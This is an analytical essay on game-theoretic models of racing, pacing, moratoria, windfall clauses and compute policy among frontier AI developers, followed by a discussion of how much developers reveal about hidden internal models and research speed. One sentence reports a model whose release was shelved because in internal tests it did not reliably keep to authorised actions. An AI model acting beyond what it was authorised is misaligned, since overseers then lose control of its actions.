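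A leader is in a better position, because the frontier stays safe until its rival catches up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. The leader paces while the follower races at full speed and catches up after 0.2 units of time (six years, if a unit is 30 years). If both then pace, the leader's slowdown is worth about 0.370 to it. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the slowdown is worth 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing all along, because the leader has gained a few safe years but lost its lead.

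Whether a slowdown is wise depends on what the follower does next, and the leader cannot be sure of that even with a perfect view of the follower's models.

Once both developers are pacing, the threat of a renewed race can keep them pacing. Suppose both plan to pace until either departs from pacing, and then to race forever, which game theorists call a grim trigger. If A speeds up, B sees it at once and speeds up too, so A gains no lead and the value of its future falls from 0.400 to 0.345. B's threat is credible because, at any hazard up to 1, racing is the best response to a rival that will always race. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a wide range of profit functions and hazards up to the upper cutoff, this trigger can sustain permanent pacing whenever both developers value it at least as much as racing.

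The threat works only if B responds quickly, because if A could hide its acceleration for a time, it would build a lead before B reacted. A single mistaken accusation would also trigger a race that never ended, but with full visibility there are no mistaken accusations.

Developers can sustain a pacing arrangement without threatening to end it permanently if one of them speeds up. They can plan to pace whenever they are level at the threshold, with any developer that falls behind racing until it draws level. A developer that speeds up from a level start gains no lead, because the other matches it immediately. Both then end up above the threshold, where they may have to pause until safety research catches up.

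Such a pause is worthwhile only if the threshold is close, because the existing models remain dangerous and profits stop growing while the developers wait. With the constant hazard of 0.9, two level developers would rather keep racing if the threshold would take more than about 0.12 units of time to reach them, or a little under four years in the 30-year reading. They would have more reason to wait if the hazard grew with distance from the threshold. But developers who could have paced from the threshold may no longer want to return to it once they are far enough above it.

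Cooperation between developers isn't necessarily safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which two developers take turns at risky development, each holding back during the other's turn, and both do better than they would by pacing. Such an agreement may still leave everyone else exposed to the hazard. The equilibrium requires developers to be patient enough that the discount rate and hazard add up to less than α, which is not true of the numbers used here.

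### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh remove the option to restart. Both developers advance at the same speed, and each permanently stops on a date it chooses. The model has no safety threshold that research could move. The danger ends once both have stopped, as it would if disaster struck at some unknown level of technology.

A developer whose rival has already stopped has a simple choice. Going on for another moment raises all its later profits by some percentage and puts them all at risk. It should stop when the hazard reaches that percentage gain, measured as a rate. This comparison gives a ceiling and a floor on how far the frontier will go:

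- The ceiling is the point at which a developer level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stay where it was.
- The floor is the point at which a developer would stop if its rival had never left the starting line, which makes it in effect a monopolist.

The argument for the ceiling works backwards from the last active developer. Suppose the race has reached the ceiling and B has already stopped. A's gain from continuing is no larger than the hazard, so A stops. Now suppose both are still active. A knows that if it stops, B will see this and, as the last active developer, stop too. Stopping lets A end the danger at once and keep its share of the market. Even in the best case for continuing, where B advances no further, A's extra profit wouldn't justify the risk. Neither developer goes further, provided each trusts the other to reason this way.

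The floor depends on the paper's assumption that a rival's progress never reduces a developer's proportional gain. Under this assumption, the last developer in the race will continue if a monopolist would.

In one of the paper's examples, developers compete for market share, and the market is worth more to a developer as its own technology improves. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's parameter values, the hazard starts at 0.2 and is multiplied by e^0.4 per unit of time, an increase of about half. The table also gives the date the two developers would choose if they could commit to stopping together.

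| Stopping point | Time | Hazard then | Chance of disaster before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common date for both | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

Even with perfect visibility, then, the two developers may run more than three times the risk they would choose jointly. They cannot hold to the earlier date because each would want to continue a little after the other stopped. At time 1.01, a developer's own proportional gain is still 0.8, against a hazard of 0.3. The same incentive rules out any plan to stop together before the ceiling, so in every equilibrium the two either both stop at the ceiling or stop at different times before it. When Fudenberg and Koh designate one developer to stop first, both reach the ceiling under the values in the table. If market share responded much more sharply to capability, the two would stop earlier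 and at different times.

Rivalry adds less in markets where better technology only lowers the cost of making a product. In one of their examples, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59, so a monopolist would go almost as far as two competitors. Both dates come earlier in a larger market, because firms that already earn high margins gain proportionally less from cutting costs.

The ceiling in one paper and the upper cutoff in the other both mark the point where the danger outweighs what a developer gains from its own progress, regardless of how that progress affects its rival. The papers differ about hazards below that point. A developer that can restart can make an earlier slowdown hold by threatening to race again. Stopping for good removes that threat, but it also lets the rival stop without fearing that the developer will return.

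AI companies are closer to the reversible case. A company that suspends training usually keeps its chips and most of its staff, so it could respond if a rival broke an agreement to pause. Its rivals also have reason to doubt that it will stay stopped, because it could resume training.

### Laggards that gamble

In both of these models, danger comes only from developers at the frontier, so a leader can safely wait for a follower to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about states, however, allows a laggard to cause a disaster by using technology it does not yet understand.

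Two states gain knowledge at random times, moving through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. At the third level, the technology is safe, and the first state to use it is certain to win. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins safely, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if its rival wins safely. The number *e*, called enmity, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much worse a state finds its rival's safe victory than its own.

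Suppose a laggard is sure to lose the race if it waits. If it gambles by using its best technology now, it has a 39 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise, it still loses. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, and a rival's victory as a loss equal to the laggard's enmity. If enmity is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 from waiting and 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.41 from gambling, so the laggard gambles. If enmity is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 from waiting and 0.21 from gambling, so it waits. It gambles only when enmity is above 0.22. If the chance of winning were only 4 per cent, with the same risk of disaster, that threshold would be 0.73. A laggard that might catch up by waiting has more to lose by gambling, so it would need stronger enmity to gamble.

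A laggard that catches up can be more cautious, because it can match the performance of its old technology with a version that it understands. In one illustration from Stafford and colleagues, that version carries a risk of 1 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the newest technology. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard stays out of the race until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports both results.

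A capable laggard also worries the leader. Since a disaster would hurt both, the leader may use its own technology sooner to end the race before the laggard risks causing one.

These results change the advice one would give a leader. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down loses its advantage but never makes the follower more dangerous. If the follower could cause a disaster with immature technology, the leader would want to know how the follower felt about losing. For AI companies, it matters whether a less capable model in careless hands can do as much damage as the best model. If only frontier models can cause a catastrophe, companies that lag behind are mostly a commercial threat.

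A leader could also offer the laggard something in return for not gambling. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides may keep to the pact without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, whether they do depends on the size of the gap between them.

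### A moratorium out of self-interest

The game between two states by Roussel and colleagues has three regions much like those of Fudenberg and Koh, and a fourth when one state is well ahead. Each state chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built. A pausing state moves more slowly but can still win, and if it does there is no danger.

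A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C* to both. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

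*B*, the advantage that racing gives over a pausing rival, equals (1 − *s*)/σ. A larger σ means the contest depends more on luck and less on capability.

When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), σ is 0.1 and the states are level, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. In between, each does what it expects the other to do. A gap between the states changes the picture:

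| Leader's chance of winning | Catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good | Four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 73% | Both race | Both pause or both race |
| 88% | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

A developer with a clear lead has little to gain from racing, so it pauses first. The pause gives the laggard a chance to catch up, so the laggard races unless it fears catastrophe enough to pause too. If the laggard is that fearful, a clear lead is better for a moratorium than an even contest, because the leader's decision to pause does not depend on trusting the laggard.

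A smaller prize for winning or a greater role for luck makes a moratorium possible in more cases. When σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for two evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium need not go against a state's interests. But the pause they model is closer to perfectly safe pacing than to a ban, because two pausing states still compete to build superintelligence and one of them gets it without risk. The thresholds would be different if pausing left some danger, or if a ban kept both states from getting superintelligence.

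The 15 per cent figure is also uncertain. It rests on surveys in which roughly 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters of this size, but they were not estimating the risk from one state's decision to race. If the risk were 5 per cent, the minimum cost at which two evenly matched states could sustain a pause would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. The preprint argues that governments increasingly see the cost as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how bad a government would consider a catastrophe compared with its rival's victory.

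### More developers, disputed danger and safety research

All these calculations concern two players. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the ceiling extends to any number of developers, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice. But with five developers, the first to stop has to count on four others to draw the same conclusion in turn. The pacing arrangement is also more fragile with more developers, because the hazard depends on whoever is ahead. If two of three developers pause and the third carries on above the threshold, the two that paused are no safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding developers makes each one race harder, provided the total hazard from a given research effort does not depend on their number. Stafford and colleagues report that their main results still hold with three or more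 states.

Everyone in these models also agrees on how quickly disaster becomes likely, even if they don't know where it lies. AI developers have no such agreed figure. Suppose that, in the first example, A puts the hazard at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.4. B expects 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races. A can predict this, and at a hazard of 0.9 its best response is to race too. If A is right about the danger, both get 0.345 when they could have had 0.400. The more optimistic developer's estimate leads both to race, and showing A more of B's models would not change that. Evidence about the hazard might, if it raised B's estimate above 0.5.

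The speed of safety research, *g*, is the least realistic of the quantities that *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* holds fixed. It stays the same whether the developers race or pause, although much of the research takes place inside the companies and uses their newest models. If researchers need frontier models to make progress, pacing could slow safety research too. Suppose the hazard is 0.6. With *g* at 0.5, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.385, so the developers could sustain a slowdown. If pacing reduced *g* to 0.2, its value would fall to 0.357, less than that of racing, and they would race. Racing might instead pull staff and computing power away from safety work. The threshold would then advance faster when developers slowed down, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

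Better safety research can even increase the danger. In an example from Stafford and colleagues where enmity between the two states is fairly low, both hold back their most powerful technology when each use carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. When the risk is below about 17 per cent, they use it at every stage of the race. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using a technology that was still very dangerous. Faster safety progress has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it moves the point at which the danger begins and lets the developers advance without any risk.

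Both developers benefit when safety research raises the threshold, whoever paid for it. If they could choose how much to spend on safety, each would therefore also have a reason to leave the expense to the other and spend its own money on capability.

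## How the prize and the number of developers set the speed

A developer that speeds up improves only its own chance of arriving first, but it adds to the danger for every developer. Both effects push it to go faster than the developers would choose together. Gan estimates how much each effect contributes by comparing three competing developers with the same three under a common rule that sets one speed to maximise their joint payoff. The joint payoff excludes customers' gains from better models and the harm a disaster would do to anyone other than the developers.

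### The value of a month

Gan's model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5 per cent of its compute to safety research, chooses a fixed share of up to 95 per cent for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever share it chooses.

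A developer that uses half its compute for capability research finishes in 18 months. One that uses a quarter takes only about four months longer, partly because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each level of capability.

Danger comes from using a model and from training a stronger one whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of this research at the 5 per cent share cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches dangerous capabilities, but spends longer exposed to the hazard at each level.

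Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period). A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of disaster, and a value of 1 per cent a month means that each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01. The value can be negative if safety research achieves too little.

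If no disaster strikes, each developer keeps a business worth, say, 1, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

Three level developers each expect a payoff of 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. If one of them arrives a month earlier, its chance of the prize rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of its payoff. Getting the payoff a month sooner is worth another 0.25 per cent, for a total gain of 2.75 per cent. A developer that speeds up alone adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add together, so it keeps speeding up until a month's delay by the whole industry would be worth 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 per cent of its payoff.

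Under a common rule, all developers arrive at the same time, so none can win the prize by being faster. Delay is then worthwhile as long as each month of it is worth more than 0.25 per cent, the loss from receiving the money a month later. In general, a month's delay must be worth more than *r* under a common rule and more than *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π in a race. Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the advantage from arriving early, and π the prize's share of everything at stake.

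| | Threshold (% a month) | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No advantage from arriving early | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Disaster is more likely in the race than under the common rule, both because arriving early brings an advantage and because developers ignore some of the hazard they add. The share of this gap that the contest explains depends on which of these two forces is removed first. Removing the advantage of arriving early first lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If developers already counted all the hazard they added, removing that advantage would lower the chance only from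 33 to 6 per cent, or 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm it does will take greater risks for any reward, including the prize.

The common rule in this model is extreme because it gives capability research only 0.06 per cent of compute for almost six years. The takeoff ends only because compute keeps doubling, and by the last month that share is more compute than the developer owned at the start. Investors probably would not keep paying for such growth. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best common share would be 7.7 per cent and the chance of disaster 47 per cent.

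### Where the calibration fails

The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to whatever value makes them choose that share. The model therefore can't show that the prize causes developers to put so much compute into research. It shows that if they did, and if the danger were this great, impatience and shared risk would explain only 0.75 of the 8.25 per cent.

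With a 25 per cent chance of disaster at full speed, the contest matters less. Removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap and removing it second closes 20 per cent, for an average of 44 per cent. If the chance of disaster is below about 11.8 per cent, the calibration fails, because developers would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. This is a problem because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan expects the risk of a full-speed takeoff to be higher than estimates that do not assume one, which is reasonable, but how much higher remains open.

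The calibration also fails when the takeoff would last less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes it an equilibrium to put 50 per cent of compute into capability research. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so finishing sooner avoids more of it. If the contest keeps its original strength, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95 per cent of their compute into capability research. This failure suggests a faster race than Gan assumed.

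Developers in this model also choose one research share for the whole period. They cannot watch a rival and respond, so they cannot make the threats that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Raising the share of compute that every developer spends on safety to 25 per cent would lower the chance of disaster from 75 to 54 per cent. The developers would respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research and leaving none for customers, which would offset part of the reduction in risk. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower the risk to 4.1 per cent. Audits of safety work, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, therefore leave developers with an incentive to hurry.

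One developer's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule for all. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the others slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. Rivals slow in response to a small cut only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each developer's own business, or 3 times for three developers and 8 times for four. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up.

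### More developers

In Gan's model, two competing developers use 11 per cent of their compute for research, and the chance of disaster is 53 per cent. With four developers, research rises to the maximum of 95 per cent and the chance of disaster to 81 per cent, because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the hazard it adds.

These figures assume that adding developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new developer instead adds its own full hazard to the total, a fourth developer slightly lowers the threshold, from 8.25 to about 8.0 per cent a month, because each developer's chance of winning the prize matters less relative to its own business. Total risk still rises with each added developer in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one developer to five.

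*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. In its model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's, newcomers bring their own compute. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

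They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect to end up worse off. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. In a made-up example, each firm loses 50 in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 50 if there is no catastrophe. If one firm stays out, the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent, so that firm expects to lose 15. If it joins, the risk rises to 35 per cent, but the firm gets a one-in-four chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. It then expects to lose 17.5 and gain about 8.1, a net loss of 9.4, so it joins. Such a firm could sincerely call for regulation while spending heavily on the race.

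Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful than Gan about the effect of a single firm's restraint. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, their model implies that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed. In Gan's model, whether competitors slow down depends on the size of the prize.

Other work reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the danger arises once there are two competitors, and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In its model, all players end up equally active, and the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the contrast probably comes from the models' assumptions rather than a difference in outlook. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci,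 2026) finds that competition can even make firms too slow to deploy AI, when each waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. But it also finds a race to the bottom when being first brings a large advantage.

Merging developers would therefore lower the risk in some of these models, but the case for merging is weaker than it looks from Gan's figures alone. Customers would also lose some of the usual benefits of competition, which the developers in Gan's model do not consider.

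### The price of compute

A government or cloud provider could also change how fast developers move by changing what they pay for compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all.

The effect of the price of compute on the risk of disaster depends on three quantities. A 1 per cent increase in the compute a developer spends on safety improves its odds of avoiding disaster by α per cent. A 1 per cent increase in the compute it spends on performance raises performance by β per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra performance worsens those odds by θ per cent. For identical developers, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

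Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line for θ is 1, and cheaper compute leads a developer to double both kinds of spending. This multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). The odds fall by 29 per cent if θ is 2 and rise by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. Taxing compute would help in the first case and do harm in the second. Jensen and colleagues found little research on how safety improves with compute, so it is hard to say which case is more realistic.

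According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always speed up the race, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, more resources make a catastrophe less likely because firms spend part of them on safety. Together, the two papers give little support to a general tax or a general subsidy.

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the chance of disaster fall towards zero, because rivals become practically unable to compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. This works only if the developer wants performance solely to win. A developer that earned more from a better model would have a reason to keep improving performance even without a rival.

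A modest subsidy can make the race more dangerous, even when it goes to the developer that fears disaster more. The rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to compensate. Subsidising the less cautious developer instead takes some pressure off it, while the cautious one sacrifices less safety to compete because it fears disaster. This was the safer choice in many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried. They tested their claims numerically at selected values but did not prove them, and their model does not let developers enter or leave the race.

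### Sharing the winnings

Developers could also make winning matter less. Under a windfall clause, they promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which developers gain speed by cutting safety. The donations benefit winner and loser alike, so a larger pledge reduces how much a developer loses by coming second.

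The formulas also apply to two developers whose capabilities vary at random. Suppose each values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, and would value the donation of the whole prize at 0.7.

| Share of winnings pledged | Chance of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 |

If both developers pledge everything, neither gains by cutting safety to win. Both would sign if they valued the donations at more than about 0.58. Adding competitors makes them more willing to sign, because the race without a pledge becomes more dangerous.

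In Gan's model, a smaller prize would help less. Cutting the prize from three times the value of each developer's business to just that value lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 49 per cent. Removing the link between the prize and speed still leaves a 12 per cent chance, because each developer continues to bear only a third of the hazard it adds.

Getting every developer to sign is also difficult. A developer that didn't sign the clause would benefit from the safer race without giving anything up, so Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once all competitors have signed, which means a single refusal would block it.

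Bova and colleagues also argue that developers would rarely want to withdraw on learning who is ahead. But in a little over half of cases in their own example, the leader would prefer to withdraw, because it is far enough ahead to be perfectly safe without the pledge and values keeping the whole prize at 1 but donating it at only 0.7. In the model, withdrawing at that point adds no danger. A greater worry is that a developer could keep the pledge until it wins and then refuse to donate the prize. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If its rivals expected it to refuse, the pledge would do little to slow them down.

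A promise about profits also does not address other reasons for wanting to be first. A developer that wants to influence how the world uses advanced AI would still lose that influence by coming second.

### Publishing every finding

Gan's open-source case removes both forces. Every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier, arrive on the same date, and cannot win the prize by being faster.

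Publication also makes each developer take more of the danger into account. In the ordinary race, a developer that brings its own arrival forward by a month adds only a third of the hazard that would be added if the whole industry sped up by a month. With a shared frontier, research that brings one developer's arrival forward by a month does the same for everyone, so it adds the full hazard. Each developer therefore stops at the same point as under the common rule, where a month of delay is worth 0.25 per cent. Developers don't have to rely on each other's promises to go slowly, but they do have to trust that the others are publishing everything.

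Gan calls complete and immediate publication a benchmark that real releases would not meet. A developer that delays publishing its findings has a head start until they appear, which brings back part of the contest. Withholding research has the same effect. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings. Restricting publication to domestic developers would require a way to keep everyone else from reading the findings.

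The assumption that everyone arrives together is also strong. Developers with identical methods still need compute to train a model, and one with twice as much could turn a published finding into a better product sooner. Developers would then still compete, but to buy chips. Publication could also bring in new developers by sparing them the research that others had paid for. These entrants would add no danger if only the shared frontier were dangerous, but they would if, as Stafford and colleagues assume, a developer that is behind can cause a disaster with technology it does not yet understand.

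## What developers see of each other's progress and what they choose to show

Leading AI companies are all less open than the developers in Gan's open-source case. They keep their newest models and best methods private for a time, and choose which results to publish. Their rivals have to infer the rest, and may know a lot about one part of a developer's work and almost nothing about another.

### Four things a developer can hide

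| A developer can hide | Outsiders can see | Outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Its level of capability | Released models, their benchmark scores, and leaks about unreleased models | How good the best internal model is, unless the developer lets someone test it |
| Its speed of research | The dates and scores of successive releases, data-centre construction, hiring | Progress since the last release, and what caused it |
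| Its split of compute between capability and safety | Public pledges, published safety research, complaints from departing staff | How many chips each team gets |
| A decision to stop | Announcements, and a long interval between releases | Whether a training run is under way |

A released model is the best evidence of capability because rivals can test it themselves. Leaks come earlier but provide less information. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had told the company's board about a discovery called Q*. In July 2024, it reported that the work had continued under the name Strawberry. Rivals couldn't test the result until OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. For about ten months, they had reason to think that OpenAI had found a new way to make models reason, but they didn't know how it worked or how well.

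Testers with access to an unreleased model can't always determine how capable it is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The plausible range was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

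Rivals can estimate how fast a developer's research is moving by comparing the scores of its successive releases, but the estimate leaves out any progress since the last release. New buildings and job advertisements don't reveal that progress, because they show only the resources the developer is putting in.

How a developer divides its compute is even harder to observe. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that much, a shortfall no outsider could have measured at the time. By the time of the report, the team's leaders had resigned, and one had complained publicly about a shortage of compute.

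A developer that has stopped looks much like one that is preparing its next model, since neither is releasing anything. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh call the time a rival takes to learn of a stop the detection lag. This lag can be long even when the developer talks openly about slowing down. Amodei called for pacing the frontier on 12 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR later learned that Anthropic had finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, so the training didn't break any promise to stop alone. But rivals who watched only Anthropic's releases couldn't have known whether it had stopped.

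### How long internal models stay hidden

The deployment lag, the time between building a capability internally and releasing it, has ranged from weeks to most of a year. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. Anthropic stated in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It released Claude to customers in March 2023.

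More recent models have followed the same pattern. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use as normal for the most advanced models. It reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. After the announcement, rivals knew that the model existed but could not freely test it, because Anthropic limited who could use it.

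Some models remain internal for months after training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. The July model was still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, at least three months after its training ended.

A safety problem can delay a model's release indefinitely. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the actions OpenAI had authorised.

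In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so the manuscripts are better evidence of capability than an announcement would have been. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Outsiders also can't tell from the manuscripts how often the model failed or how much computing power it needed.

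METR's list also included a 2022 model that Anthropic had not released. The known cases may understate how much developers hide, because there is no public record of a model that its developer neither releases nor mentions.

A developer can wait a long time to release a model and still have only a short lead over its rivals. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described it as about as capable as Mythos, or slightly less so, at carrying out a cyberattack.

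### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

The best public evidence about hidden research speed comes from METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR saw internal test scores and training data and interviewed about 15 staff members. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

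Anthropic had published a research speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. At 1.7, a year of research produces as much progress as about 20 months did before, and at 1.9 it produces as much as about 23. The difference is well within the margin of error, since METR's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

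The internal models affect the shape of the trend as well as its slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that they rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The released models alone could support that reading, and a rival that saw only the jump might have expected the old pace to resume.

Outside forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, estimated that engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic was going about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. Overall progress could still have sped up by less, because faster programming does not shorten the wait for an experiment to finish.

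Insiders can also misjudge how fast they are progressing. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers and partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that its own main measure covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate real improvement.

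The nonprofit METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic had sped up, and that METR attributed most of the gain to AI assistance, without learning which methods to copy. News of the acceleration could still prompt a close rival to work faster.

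METR (2026) had raised similar problems in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey of model use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

Public and private accounts can also differ in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic also put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Anthropic may have chosen the public wording in good faith,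 but a rival reading it would not have learned how close to two the company thought it was.

### Why developers reveal, conceal or exaggerate

A developer with a strong internal model has good reasons to reveal it. Investors and customers pay for capability, and researchers want to work where the best models are. Rivals that are far behind may also give up if they see a large lead.

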